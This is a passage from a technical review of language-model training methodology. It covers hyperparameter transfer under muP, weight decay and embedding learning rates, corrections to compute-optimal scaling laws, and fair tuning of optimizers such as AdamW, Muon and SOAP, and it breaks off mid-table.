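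They also state that the original work stopped at 340 million parameters, but Zuhri and colleagues also trained a pair of 1.8B models. At that size, Softpick scored 2.5 to 5.9 points below softmax on all four accuracy benchmarks, and the gap in training loss grew from 0.004 at 340M to 0.12. One of their hypotheses is that too many heads stay switched off. At the end of training, about 21% of heads were inactive in the 1.8B model, against 9% in the 340M one. If this is the cause, the 2026 version might avoid the problem because its heads can hardly ever switch off completely. Nobody has compared the two versions directly, and the studies differ in data, context length and learning rate. The gains at 1.2B and 3B are therefore evidence for a related function and do not replicate results for the original.

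HyperConnections illustrate the opposite error, which is to blame a method for failing when the study didn't fully implement it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (*Hyper-Connections*, 2024) replaced the single running total between layers with several parallel streams and let the network learn how to mix them. Zhao and colleagues couldn't access each block's input in their shared code, so they left out the input mixing and built a simpler version with two streams, one of which was a slow-moving average.

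Zhu and colleagues tested how much the mixing between streams matters. Their standard version with four streams had reduced the loss on one validation set by 0.030 compared with the baseline. When they stopped training the connections that mix the streams, the loss rose by 0.021, reversing most of that improvement.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method may need very large models, and they attribute the original gains to one with 671 billion parameters. That is the size of DeepSeek-V3, which they cite as using the method. But the language models that Zhu and colleagues trained had at most 7 billion parameters, and the gain of 0.030 came from an ordinary 1B model, smaller than the one on which the 2026 version failed. Zhu and colleagues did, however, train on 500 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Zhao and colleagues used. The missing connections and the shorter training are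 therefore both more plausible explanations for the failure than model size. Separating them would require running the full method on 23 billion tokens.

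## Carrying training settings from small models to large ones

The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one, and training a large model repeatedly to test different values is too expensive. Engineers therefore tune a *proxy model*, a small version of the same design, and use its settings for the *target model* they want to train. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) searched for settings on a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens, then used them to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so one run of the target used about as much compute as 420 runs of the proxy.

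Tuning settings on a small model saves money only if they still work on the large one. For example, HybridNorm may have diverged at 3 billion parameters because its learning rate was carried over unchanged.

### What it means for a setting to transfer

The optimal learning rate $\eta^*(n, L, B, T)$ is the one that gives the lowest final loss in a network of width $n$ (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) and depth $L$, trained with batch size $B$ for $T$ steps. Transfer is simplest when $\eta^*$ stays the same as one of these quantities grows. Transfer is nearly as useful when $\eta^*$ changes by a factor that engineers can calculate in advance. A *parameterization* is a set of such factors, which lets engineers tune one base value on the small proxy model and compute the rest.

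This definition is a little too easy to satisfy, as Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out. Anyone who has fitted a trend to the best learning rates can build the trend into the rules, and the base value will then look constant. They therefore measured how good the transfer is. With $\nu = \log_2 \eta$, the loss near its minimum is roughly a parabola:

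$$L(\nu; n) \approx L^*(n) + \tfrac{1}{2} H(n)\,\big(\nu - \nu^*(n)\big)^2$$

If $H$ is 0.1, a learning rate that is off by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.05. Kalra and Barkeshli's *predictability error* measures the misfit between a formula of this kind and the losses observed at all widths. Their *robustness exponent* $\kappa$ is negative if the same error in the learning rate raises the loss less as the network widens. They also estimate how much higher the loss is at very large width with a given parameterization than with the best one tested.

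### Why muP lowers the learning rate as width grows

The best-known parameterization is the maximal update parameterization, or *muP*. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended it from SGD to Adam and showed how to use it to choose a large model's training settings by tuning a small one. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many openly documented language models have since used variants of it.

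Its main rule follows from a short calculation. A hidden layer computes each output as a sum over its $n$ inputs:

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, x_j$$

At the start of training, the weights are random, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The $n$ terms summed to produce each output have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one term. This offsets the $1/\sqrt{n}$ size of the weights, so the output has the same size at every width.

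An update behaves differently. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises with $h_i$. Adam moves each weight by about $\eta$ against the gradient's sign. For the same input, the output then changes by

$$\Delta h_i \approx -\eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{sign}(\delta_i x_j)\, x_j = -\eta\, \text{sign}(\delta_i) \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j|$$

Every term now has the same sign, so none cancel and the change grows in proportion to $n$. If the average $|x_j|$ is 1, a learning rate of 0.01 changes the output by about 2.6 at width 256 and by about 41 at width 4,096. To keep the change the same at both widths, the learning rate has to fall as $1/n$. Since 4,096 is 16 times 256, a rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.000625 at width 4,096.

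The rule applies only to layers that sum over the width. The *embedding layer*, which turns each token into a vector, looks up one row of a table instead of summing, so muP does not change its learning rate. It does not change the learning rate of normalisation layers either. muP also starts the output layer with smaller weights and divides attention scores by $d$, the number of entries in each vector used to compute them, instead of the standard $\sqrt{d}$.

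The calculation above covers one example and one step. The full theory assumes that updates keep lining up with the inputs this way, that the number of steps is small compared with the width, and that the amount of data stays fixed. Large training runs break all three assumptions. They take many thousands of steps, and engineers usually give bigger models more data.

People have also overstated what the theory proves. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a physics application, credits earlier muP work with a proof that the best learning rate stays constant as width grows. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof came only in 2026 and covers linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between their layers. The physics paper itself reports a clear instability when carrying the learning rate to large networks.

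### What happens to weight decay

AdamW in its current form shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, so when muP lowers $\eta$, the decay also weakens unless $\lambda$ rises by the same factor. Researchers call raising $\lambda$ this way *independent* weight decay, because the decay no longer depends on muP's change to the learning rate.

| Setting | Learning rate | Coefficient $\lambda$ | Decay per step |
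|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Width 4,096, standard | 0.000625 | 0.1 | 0.0000625 |
| Width 4,096, independent | 0.000625 | 1.6 | 0.001 |

After 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate, independent weight decay has shrunk the initial random weights to practically zero, while standard weight decay has shrunk them by only about 46%.

Several teams had noticed that muP works much better with independent weight decay, and Kosson and colleagues tried to find out why. They trained LLaMA-style language models, with up to 1 billion parameters and a width of 2,048, on 20 billion tokens. The best learning rate transferred well with independent decay and poorly with standard decay. Transfer with no decay fell in between.

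Their explanation starts from relative changes. Let $W$ be a layer's weights and $Y$ its outputs:

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = A\, \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

The *alignment ratio* $A$ compares how strongly an update acts on the current inputs with how strongly the existing weights do. muP assumes that $A$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the network's width, because updates line up with the inputs and random weights do not. Under this assumption, updates should shrink relative to the weights as the network widens. But in the layers that Kosson and colleagues measured, $A$ soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, relative updates should be the same size at every width, so muP makes them too small in wide networks.

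Weight decay corrects this. Updates make the weights grow, while decay makes them shrink. Once the two balance, the relative update is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. In the example above, standard decay makes the relative update four times smaller at width 4,096 than at width 256, while independent decay leaves it unchanged. So if Kosson and colleagues are right, independent decay helps because it eventually cancels muP's rule.

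They attribute the fall in $A$ partly to batch size. An example's output changes because of its own gradient and the gradients of all the other tokens in the batch. Each other token's effect is about $\sqrt{n}$ times weaker, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. But if the gradients are unrelated, the combined effect of a batch of $B$ tokens is about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times as large as the example's own contribution. With 1,048,576 tokens in a batch and at most 6,144 inputs to a layer, that is a factor of at least 13. This estimate is poor for early training, when the gradients resemble each other and muP's assumption roughly holds.

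On this view, muP's lower learning rate contributes only a gentler start to a long run. Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing the width scaling and changing the warm-up instead. A linear warm-up over 10% or even 50% of training gave poor transfer. Adding a factor that rose exponentially from 1/16 to 1 gave good transfer, although it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. I'd put more weight on this experiment than on the alignment measurements, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the result.

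The problem may not show up in short trials because weight decay takes time to act. Someone who combines muP with a library's default AdamW may see good transfer in brief test runs but lose it in the long training run.

### The embedding layer as the cause

Kalra and Barkeshli looked elsewhere for the source of muP's advantage, comparing it with a standard parameterization in which one learning rate, falling as $1/n$, applies to the whole network. The two differ in four ways: the embedding layer's learning rate, the normalisation layers' learning rate, the initial size of the output weights and the scaling of attention scores. They trained models with all 16 combinations at widths from 128 to 2,048, for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each, with many learning rates and decay strengths.

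The standard parameterization did about as well as muP on robustness and on loss at large width, but its predictability error was roughly three times as large because its loss curves were jagged near the best learning rate. Restoring the embedding layer's learning rate removed the jaggedness and let the standard parameterization match muP on all three measures. Giving muP the lower embedding learning rate made its loss curves jagged too.

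The embedding layer learns slowly because it shares a learning rate with the hidden layers, which need a lower rate as they get wider. At width 2,048, it learns 16 times more slowly than at width 128. This matters most early in training. When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed muP's embedding layer partway through a run, a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 in loss remained at the end, and it was larger for earlier switches. It is less clear why a layer that learns too slowly should make training unstable, which they call counterintuitive and do not explain.

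Kalra and Barkeshli ran only one seed per configuration, so their results should be read with some caution. Changing the attention scaling alone also made transfer brittle, whether they added muP's version to the standard parameterization or removed it from muP, so the embedding layer isn't the only part that matters. Their robustness exponent is $\kappa = \alpha - 2\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ is how fast the best learning rate settles as width grows. If the best rate barely moves, the data cannot determine $\beta$. They then prefer a high value, up to a cap of 2, which can lower $\kappa$ by as much as 4. That choice may partly explain muP's reported value of −2.64.

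Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) tuned separate learning rates for the embedding layer and three other parts of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They found no significant gain over one well-chosen rate, and on a 4-billion-parameter model the two final losses were within 0.01 of each other. Their models had QK-Norm, but when they calculated the attention logits without it, the logits grew with width, as muP's theory predicts for standard networks. They suggest that newer architectures have removed part of the problem muP was meant to solve.

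QK-Norm cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used it and did gain from separate settings. At 50 million parameters, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training as separate settings to reach the same loss. At the target size, they still needed about 1.3 times as much. Mlodozeniec and colleagues searched over several settings together, whereas Zhou and colleagues tuned one part's learning rate at a time, which can miss gains that require two changes at once.

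### Whether the two explanations conflict

The two teams mostly studied different questions. Kosson and colleagues varied the hidden layers' learning rate and kept the embedding layer's rate the same at every width. Kalra and Barkeshli varied the embedding layer's rate, and in every run they applied the $1/n$ rule to the hidden layers and used independent decay. Neither team's runs can therefore refute the other's main result, and both results could be true of the same network.

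The two studies disagree about whether transfer needs weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found reliable transfer without decay in their most stable configurations, and in runs of fixed length, more decay worsened the estimated loss at large width. Kosson and colleagues found that without decay, transfer was only partial and performance was worse. Their runs used twice as many tokens, which could explain part of the difference. When Kalra and Barkeshli gave larger models proportionally more data, weight decay no longer worsened the estimated loss, but transfer became less robust as decay increased.

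A direct test would try all eight combinations of the two hidden-layer rules, the two embedding rules and the two kinds of decay, each at several widths and learning rates and with several seeds. Until someone runs it, engineers have good reason to keep the embedding layer's learning rate constant and to use independent decay, but weaker grounds for predicting which of the two will fix a particular failure.

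### Depth, batch size and training length

muP's original rules cover only width. Depth needs its own rule, because more layers add more to the running total that passes between them. The usual remedy multiplies each layer's contribution by $m_L^{-\alpha}$, where $m_L$ is the ratio of the new depth to the old and $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Going from 12 layers to 48 would then halve each contribution or quarter it.

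Dey and colleagues, who developed a depth rule called CompleteP, had reported that transfer gets worse at $\alpha = 0.5$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that transfer works at both ends of the range, with three seeds per setting. They also found that the earlier work had derived the wrong scaling for Adam's $\epsilon$ in the embedding layer, and that its published code used one $\epsilon$ for all weights, contrary to its own recommendation. This may be why the results differ, although nobody has confirmed it. If so, a sound depth rule looked faulty because of a constant that most people never change.

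Depth transfer also depends on the architecture. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about depth transfer. It reports that the learning rate did not transfer for nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weights at a fixed norm, but transferred almost perfectly for a modified version with different scaling rules.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that the best learning rate does not transfer across batch sizes or training lengths without a correction. Gradient noise moves the weights like a random walk, which covers a distance of about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps of length $\eta$. Keeping that distance constant requires halving the learning rate when the number of steps quadruples, which is close to what they measured. A larger batch has less noise and takes fewer steps to cover the same data, so when the batch size doubles, the learning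 rate and the decay coefficient are both multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. They expect the rule to fail for very large batches, where the steps become too coarse for the approximation behind it.

Other measurements give different exponents for training length. Zhou and colleagues fitted

$$\eta^* \propto N^{-0.22}\, D^{-0.35}$$

for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. With 16 times as much data, their formula multiplies the learning rate by 0.38 and the square-root rule multiplies it by 0.25. Earlier fits that Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite have exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size, which would mean anything from 0.44 to 0.14. The studies used different schedules, so the exponents need not agree, but then an exponent from one recipe is a risky guide to another. Theory is not much help yet. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls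 longer training a major challenge for transfer and analyses it only in linear networks.

Even the best shape for a learning rate schedule changes with training length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules at five training lengths and found that the best schedule for a short run never matched the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. An engineer who picks a schedule by its loss partway through training will therefore tend to pick one that lowers the learning rate too soon.

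### Alternatives to muP

Zhou and colleagues also compared their fitted formula with an extended version of muP that adds rules for depth, weight decay and training length. They fitted the formula on models of 0.55 to 3 billion parameters and used a 2-billion-parameter proxy for muP, then used each method to train models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The formula gave better benchmark scores at both sizes. After a further 100 billion tokens of high-quality data, the 4B model trained with the formula scored 43.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the one trained with muP scored 42.2%. On MMLU's Chinese counterpart, they scored 42.8% and 40.6%, respectively.

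These gaps are modest. In the comparison of transformer changes described earlier, new hardware alone changed individual task scores by up to 2.9 points. The muP runs may also have had the wrong weight decay. Zhou and colleagues write that they changed the decay coefficient in proportion to the learning rate. Read literally, this means the coefficient falls when the learning rate does, which is the opposite of independent decay. The result is evidence against this extended version of muP on these models, and weaker evidence against muP in general.

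With its published coefficient of 38.4588, and with $N$ in parameters and $D$ in tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00006 for the smallest model at 120 billion tokens, which is below the lowest rate in the search, 0.00008. Anyone reusing the formula would first have to find out which units it assumes.

Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, object that muP only moves the tuning to a proxy, and that each new architecture needs a new proxy. Their method splits pairs of weight matrices into directions of fixed length and a separate set of scales, and sets each matrix's learning rate from its shape. They chose the rule's one free constant from five candidates using small image classifiers, then kept it for language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. On the language models, the method stayed competitive with ordinary training whose learning rate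 and decay they had tuned on each target. This is unusually wide transfer across data and tasks. But the rule was itself fitted to experiments, and the rest of the network, such as the embedding and normalisation layers, still needs its own learning rate.

### How tuning choices distorted a scaling law

Small models serve as proxies in research too, and there a badly chosen setting can produce a wrong scientific result. The best-documented case concerns how to divide a compute budget $C$ between model size $N$ and training data $D$. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a bigger model has to make do with less data. Researchers train many small models, find the best size for each budget and fit

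$$N^*(C) \propto C^a$$

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power $a = 0.88$, or 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated 0.50. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be 29 times larger and trained on 3.5 times as much data if the exponent is 0.73, but ten times larger and trained on ten times as much data if it is 0.50. The earlier law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues used their law to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models with a similar compute budget.

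Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the discrepancy, because the earlier study had not matched the decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other possible causes with more than 900 training runs on two datasets and 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the high exponent and then corrected the experimental choices one after another.

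| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest correction was to include the compute of the final layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. This layer turns the network's output into scores for every possible token, and it accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest.

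The warm-up length was a tuned setting that did not transfer. It was 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At small budgets, the best amount of data was less than this, so models had to train for too long just to finish warming up. This made the best model size look too small at low budgets and seem to grow too fast as the budget increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to each model's parameter count, which shortened the smallest model's warm-up by a factor of about 300.

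The optimizer settings had a similar effect. With batches of about half a million tokens, the best small models would have trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated to the larger ones. At first this worked badly with small batches, because $\beta_2 = 0.95$ averages the squared gradient over only about 20 steps, too few when each gradient is noisy. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.99 and 0.999 solved the problem. They tuned only on RefinedWeb, but the settings also worked well on the other dataset.

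Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed mismatched learning-rate decay as the cause, but matching the decay to each run hardly changed the exponent, even though it lowered the loss substantially. A fault shifts a fitted exponent only if it affects small and large models differently. Correcting either the long warm-up or the untuned optimizer had this uneven effect, lowering the loss by up to 0.5 at small scales and barely at all at larger ones.

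These errors were not apparent from the loss because they nearly cancelled. The undercounted compute made the models look more efficient than they were, and the poor settings made them look less efficient. The original curve of loss against compute therefore nearly matched the fully corrected one, even though the recommended model sizes were very different.

When researchers correct several faults in sequence, the effect attributed to each can depend on the order. Porian and colleagues checked this by applying the tuned optimizer settings without the other corrections. The exponent fell from 0.835 to 0.717, a drop of 0.118. Tuning after the first two corrections had lowered it by 0.105, so order seems to matter little for the effect of tuning. The 0.717 is also close to Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted value of 0.73.

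*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters, which make up half the total in a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song took the loss formula fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, excluded the same parameters, and simulated models in the size range of the 2020 study, which gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

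Both teams agree on the accounting error and on the small role of learning-rate decay, but Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence that it mattered, since they changed the warm-up directly and used about a thousand times more compute. They also note that larger experiments might have reduced all three faults without anyone finding them, because at larger scale the last layer uses a smaller share of the compute, a fixed warm-up takes up less of the run, and the loss depends less on exact optimizer settings.

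## Comparing optimizers when each needs its own tuning

In the scaling-law dispute, the settings suited some models better than others. Comparisons between optimizers have the same problem, and using the same settings for every optimizer doesn't fix it. The same learning rate or weight decay has a different effect in different optimizers, so a value that is right for one may be far off for another. Each optimizer needs its own tuning, but researchers who propose a new one have a reason to tune it more carefully than the baseline.

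### How a weak baseline inflates a speedup

Researchers usually express an optimizer's advantage as a *speedup*. They train a model with the new optimizer, note the final loss $L$, and work out how many tokens the baseline needs to reach the same loss:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{D_{\text{baseline}}(L)}{D_{\text{new}}(L)}$$

If the new optimizer needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4. If AdamW has a bad learning rate and needs 20 billion, the same optimizer gets a speedup of 2.

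Small tuning errors can change the measured speedup a lot because loss falls very slowly with more training. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that if loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute (a linear approximation; the exact figure is nearly 50%). A baseline whose loss is 2% too high can therefore produce an apparent speedup of 1.4 times or more by itself.

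In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026, first released in September 2025) found that many papers on new optimizers had used as their baseline AdamW trained with a recipe taken from GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Several of those papers had claimed a twofold speedup for their own optimizer.

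Tuning the baseline's learning rate doesn't always make a comparison fair, because the codebase can distort the result. Sophia, one of the optimizers with a claimed twofold speedup, was compared with a tuned AdamW. But according to Wen and colleagues, the data loader used in that comparison did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled data. In their own setup, Wen and colleagues found that Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

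### How AdamW and Muon differ

AdamW scales each weight's step separately, using that weight's own gradient history. *Muon*, the best-known of the newer optimizers, treats a layer's weights as one matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix $M$ and decomposes it into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

$$M = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\, U V^\top$$

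Dropping $\Sigma$ gives every direction the same strength. For example, take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

with strengths 4 and 2. AdamW's first step would turn every entry into 1, which leaves strengths of 2 and 0 and loses the weaker direction. Muon turns $M$ into the identity matrix, which keeps both directions at strength 1.

Computing the decomposition exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Muon usually updates only the hidden layers, while AdamW updates the embedding and normalisation layers, so a Muon run has two learning rates. Shampoo, SOAP and Kron are other *matrix-based* optimizers. SOAP rotates the gradient into directions estimated from past gradients and applies Adam there.

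AdamW and Muon work best at very different learning rates. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), the tuned learning rate for 600-million-parameter models was 0.0025 for AdamW and 0.014 for Muon.

### Tuning eleven optimizers separately

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on Llama-style models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the amount that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law recommends, and on two, four and eight times as much. They tuned the optimizers in three phases.

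1. On six combinations of model size and data, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. For AdamW, they searched eight settings, including batch size and $\epsilon$.
2. They picked out the settings whose best value shifted with scale, and tuned only those on six larger combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values from all 12 combinations and used it to choose settings for the 1.2B models.

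Changing one setting at a time can miss joint improvements, but this search was far more thorough than a few manual trials.

The best settings differed widely between optimizers. Weight decay worked best at about 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, and at about 0.1 for AdamW. Kron beat AdamW only with a weight decay of about 0.5, so researchers comparing the two at the conventional 0.1 would have rejected Kron. Doubling SOAP's learning rate eliminated its advantage over MARS, a variant of AdamW that reduces gradient noise.

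Rankings also changed during training. The loss curves of different optimizers crossed, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate decayed. Some settings lowered the loss quickly at first and then levelled off. Comparing checkpoints from the middle of a run can therefore misidentify the best optimizer.

Against the tuned baseline, no optimizer had a speedup above 1.4. The matrix-based ones did best, and for a given model size their advantage grew with the amount of data. Muon led at up to 80 tokens per parameter, and SOAP and Kron led at 160. But the speedup fell from 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, Nesterov AdamW, a minor variant of AdamW, did about as well as Muon. The improvement in loss also no longer showed up in benchmarks. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the Muon model 66.98%. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen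 and colleagues predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

### Whether the gain shrinks with model size

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the gain had shrunk because researchers had not scaled the settings properly. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and used scaling rules to choose the settings for larger models. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

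| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 130M to 1.2B | 190M to 1.4B |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160, some at 320 | 20 |
| Tokens per batch | at least 400,000, tuned | about 131,000, fixed |
| Largest model used for main tuning | 520M | 190M |
| Settings for the largest model | fitted formula | muP, with weight decay falling as 1/width |
| Muon's speedup, smallest to largest model | about 1.4 to 1.1 | about 1.4 throughout |

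Optimizers differ in how their learning rates should scale with width. Under muP, AdamW's learning rate for hidden layers falls as 1/width, and if $\lambda$ is fixed, the decay per step falls with it. Muon's learning rate can stay the same because the singular values of its update are all 1 at any width, so its decay per step also stays constant.

Qiu and colleagues found that the best decay per step falls as roughly 1/width for all the optimizers they tested. The usual practice of keeping $\lambda$ fixed as width grows is therefore about right for AdamW but gives wide Muon models too much decay. Kosson and colleagues had found that a constant decay per step transferred better, but they trained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas Qiu and colleagues trained wider models on more. This may explain the difference, because a longer run needs less decay per step to shrink the weights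 by the same total amount.

When Qiu and colleagues removed either muP or the weight-decay rule from Muon, its advantage shrank as the models grew. When they scaled both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, a rule that works for AdamW, the speedup at 1.4B fell below 1.1x. So wrong scaling can produce a decline like the one in the earlier study.

That doesn't prove it did, because Wen and colleagues had fitted Muon's learning rate to model size. Weight decay is the more likely cause. As the models grew, they readjusted AdamW's learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size, but only the learning rate for Muon. They also checked their formula with a full search at 1.2B only for AdamW. They treated a setting as unaffected by scale if a single value kept the loss within 0.0064 of the best everywhere they tested. At a loss of 3.26, that tolerance is 0.2%, or about 4% of compute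 by the approximation above, a sizeable part of a 10% gain.

The 2025 study could be biased the other way, because it used one batch size for every model, and Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's best batch size changes with scale. A different batch size might therefore have improved its AdamW baseline at 1.4B. However, Qiu and colleagues checked the larger models and found that doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay did not improve results for AdamW or the other optimizers.

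Other experiments also suggest that weight decay matters. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found that the original version of Muon, which applies no weight decay to the hidden matrices, got worse as models grew to 720 million parameters. A version with weight decay performed consistently at every size.

Kaiyue Wen, the 2026 benchmark's lead author, has since linked the shrinking gain to constant weight decay. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with *Hyperball*, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup over AdamW was about 1.1 for ordinary Muon and 1.2 to 1.3 for Muon with Hyperball. The advantage grew with longer training.

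Hyperball improves AdamW too, so Muon doesn't account for all of the recovered gain. In a public benchmark that counts training steps, AdamW reached the target loss in 5,625 steps, and its Hyperball version got below it in 4,875. A fair comparison of the two optimizers would use Hyperball with both.

In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate at every step so that its weights rotated as fast as under Hyperball. This reproduced part of Hyperball's behaviour, and they concluded that the two differ mainly in effective step size, rather than Hyperball having a better update direction. *HyperTransfer* (2026) similarly converts one kind of run into the other through the learning-rate schedule.

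The shrinking gain therefore probably comes mostly from how researchers scaled the settings, at least up to about 1.4 billion parameters. The shrinkage still matters in practice, because an engineer who adopts Muon without the right scaling rules may get only the smaller gain. The rules are also imperfect. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that Muon's best learning rate drifts with width, although in one of its two test settings the loss was so flat that the drift hardly mattered. A direct test of the scaling explanation would repeat the 1.2B Muon runs from the 2026 benchmark with several weight decays and no other changes.

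### How batch size changes the ranking

Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models to compare AdamW with other optimizers and reached a different ranking. Their clearest evidence on batch size comes from training a 124-million-parameter model on the same amount of data with different batch sizes.

With 16,000 tokens per batch, MARS and the sign-based optimizers Lion and Signum did poorly. Small batches give noisy gradients, and a sign-based optimizer moves a weight by the same amount whether its gradient is large or close to zero, so noise can easily flip the direction of a step. At 131,000 tokens, all three improved greatly. At 262,000, MARS came second to AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to AdamW. Signum roughly matched AdamW at that size.

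The sign-based optimizers Lion and Signum improved with large batches on the small model. On a 720M model with about a million tokens per batch, they did badly again, while AdEMAMix and MARS were clearly ahead of everything else, including Muon. The large-batch results on the small model would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing Lion for the larger one.

Muon beat MARS in Wen and colleagues' benchmark but not in Semenov and colleagues'. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, since they never used batches below 400,000 tokens and think MARS benefits most when gradients are noisy. Semenov and colleagues' results for the 124M model suggest the opposite, since MARS did poorly with the smallest, noisiest batches and improved as the batches grew. Their 720M model used batches larger than 400,000 tokens, and for that model Wen and colleagues point to tuning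 instead. Wen and colleagues' best learning rates for 520M models were 0.004 to 0.008, whereas Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's two learning rates separately. Rerunning the 720M comparison with the higher learning rates would test this explanation.

Inherited defaults can also reverse a ranking. SOAP's developers reported that it beat AdamW under settings common in popular codebases: a learning rate that ends at 10% of its peak, very little weight decay and a small extra penalty called z-loss. Semenov and colleagues trained a 583M-parameter model with batches of 2 million tokens to approximate that setup. When they lowered the final learning rate to 1% of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and removed z-loss, AdamW beat SOAP.

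### Results from larger runs

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) reports NVIDIA's comparisons on two much larger models. One had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion used per token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion used per token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The table gives their benchmark scores in percent. The 30B runs and the 72B AdamW run used batches of 25 million tokens, while the 72B Muon run used batches of 50 million.

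| Benchmark | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
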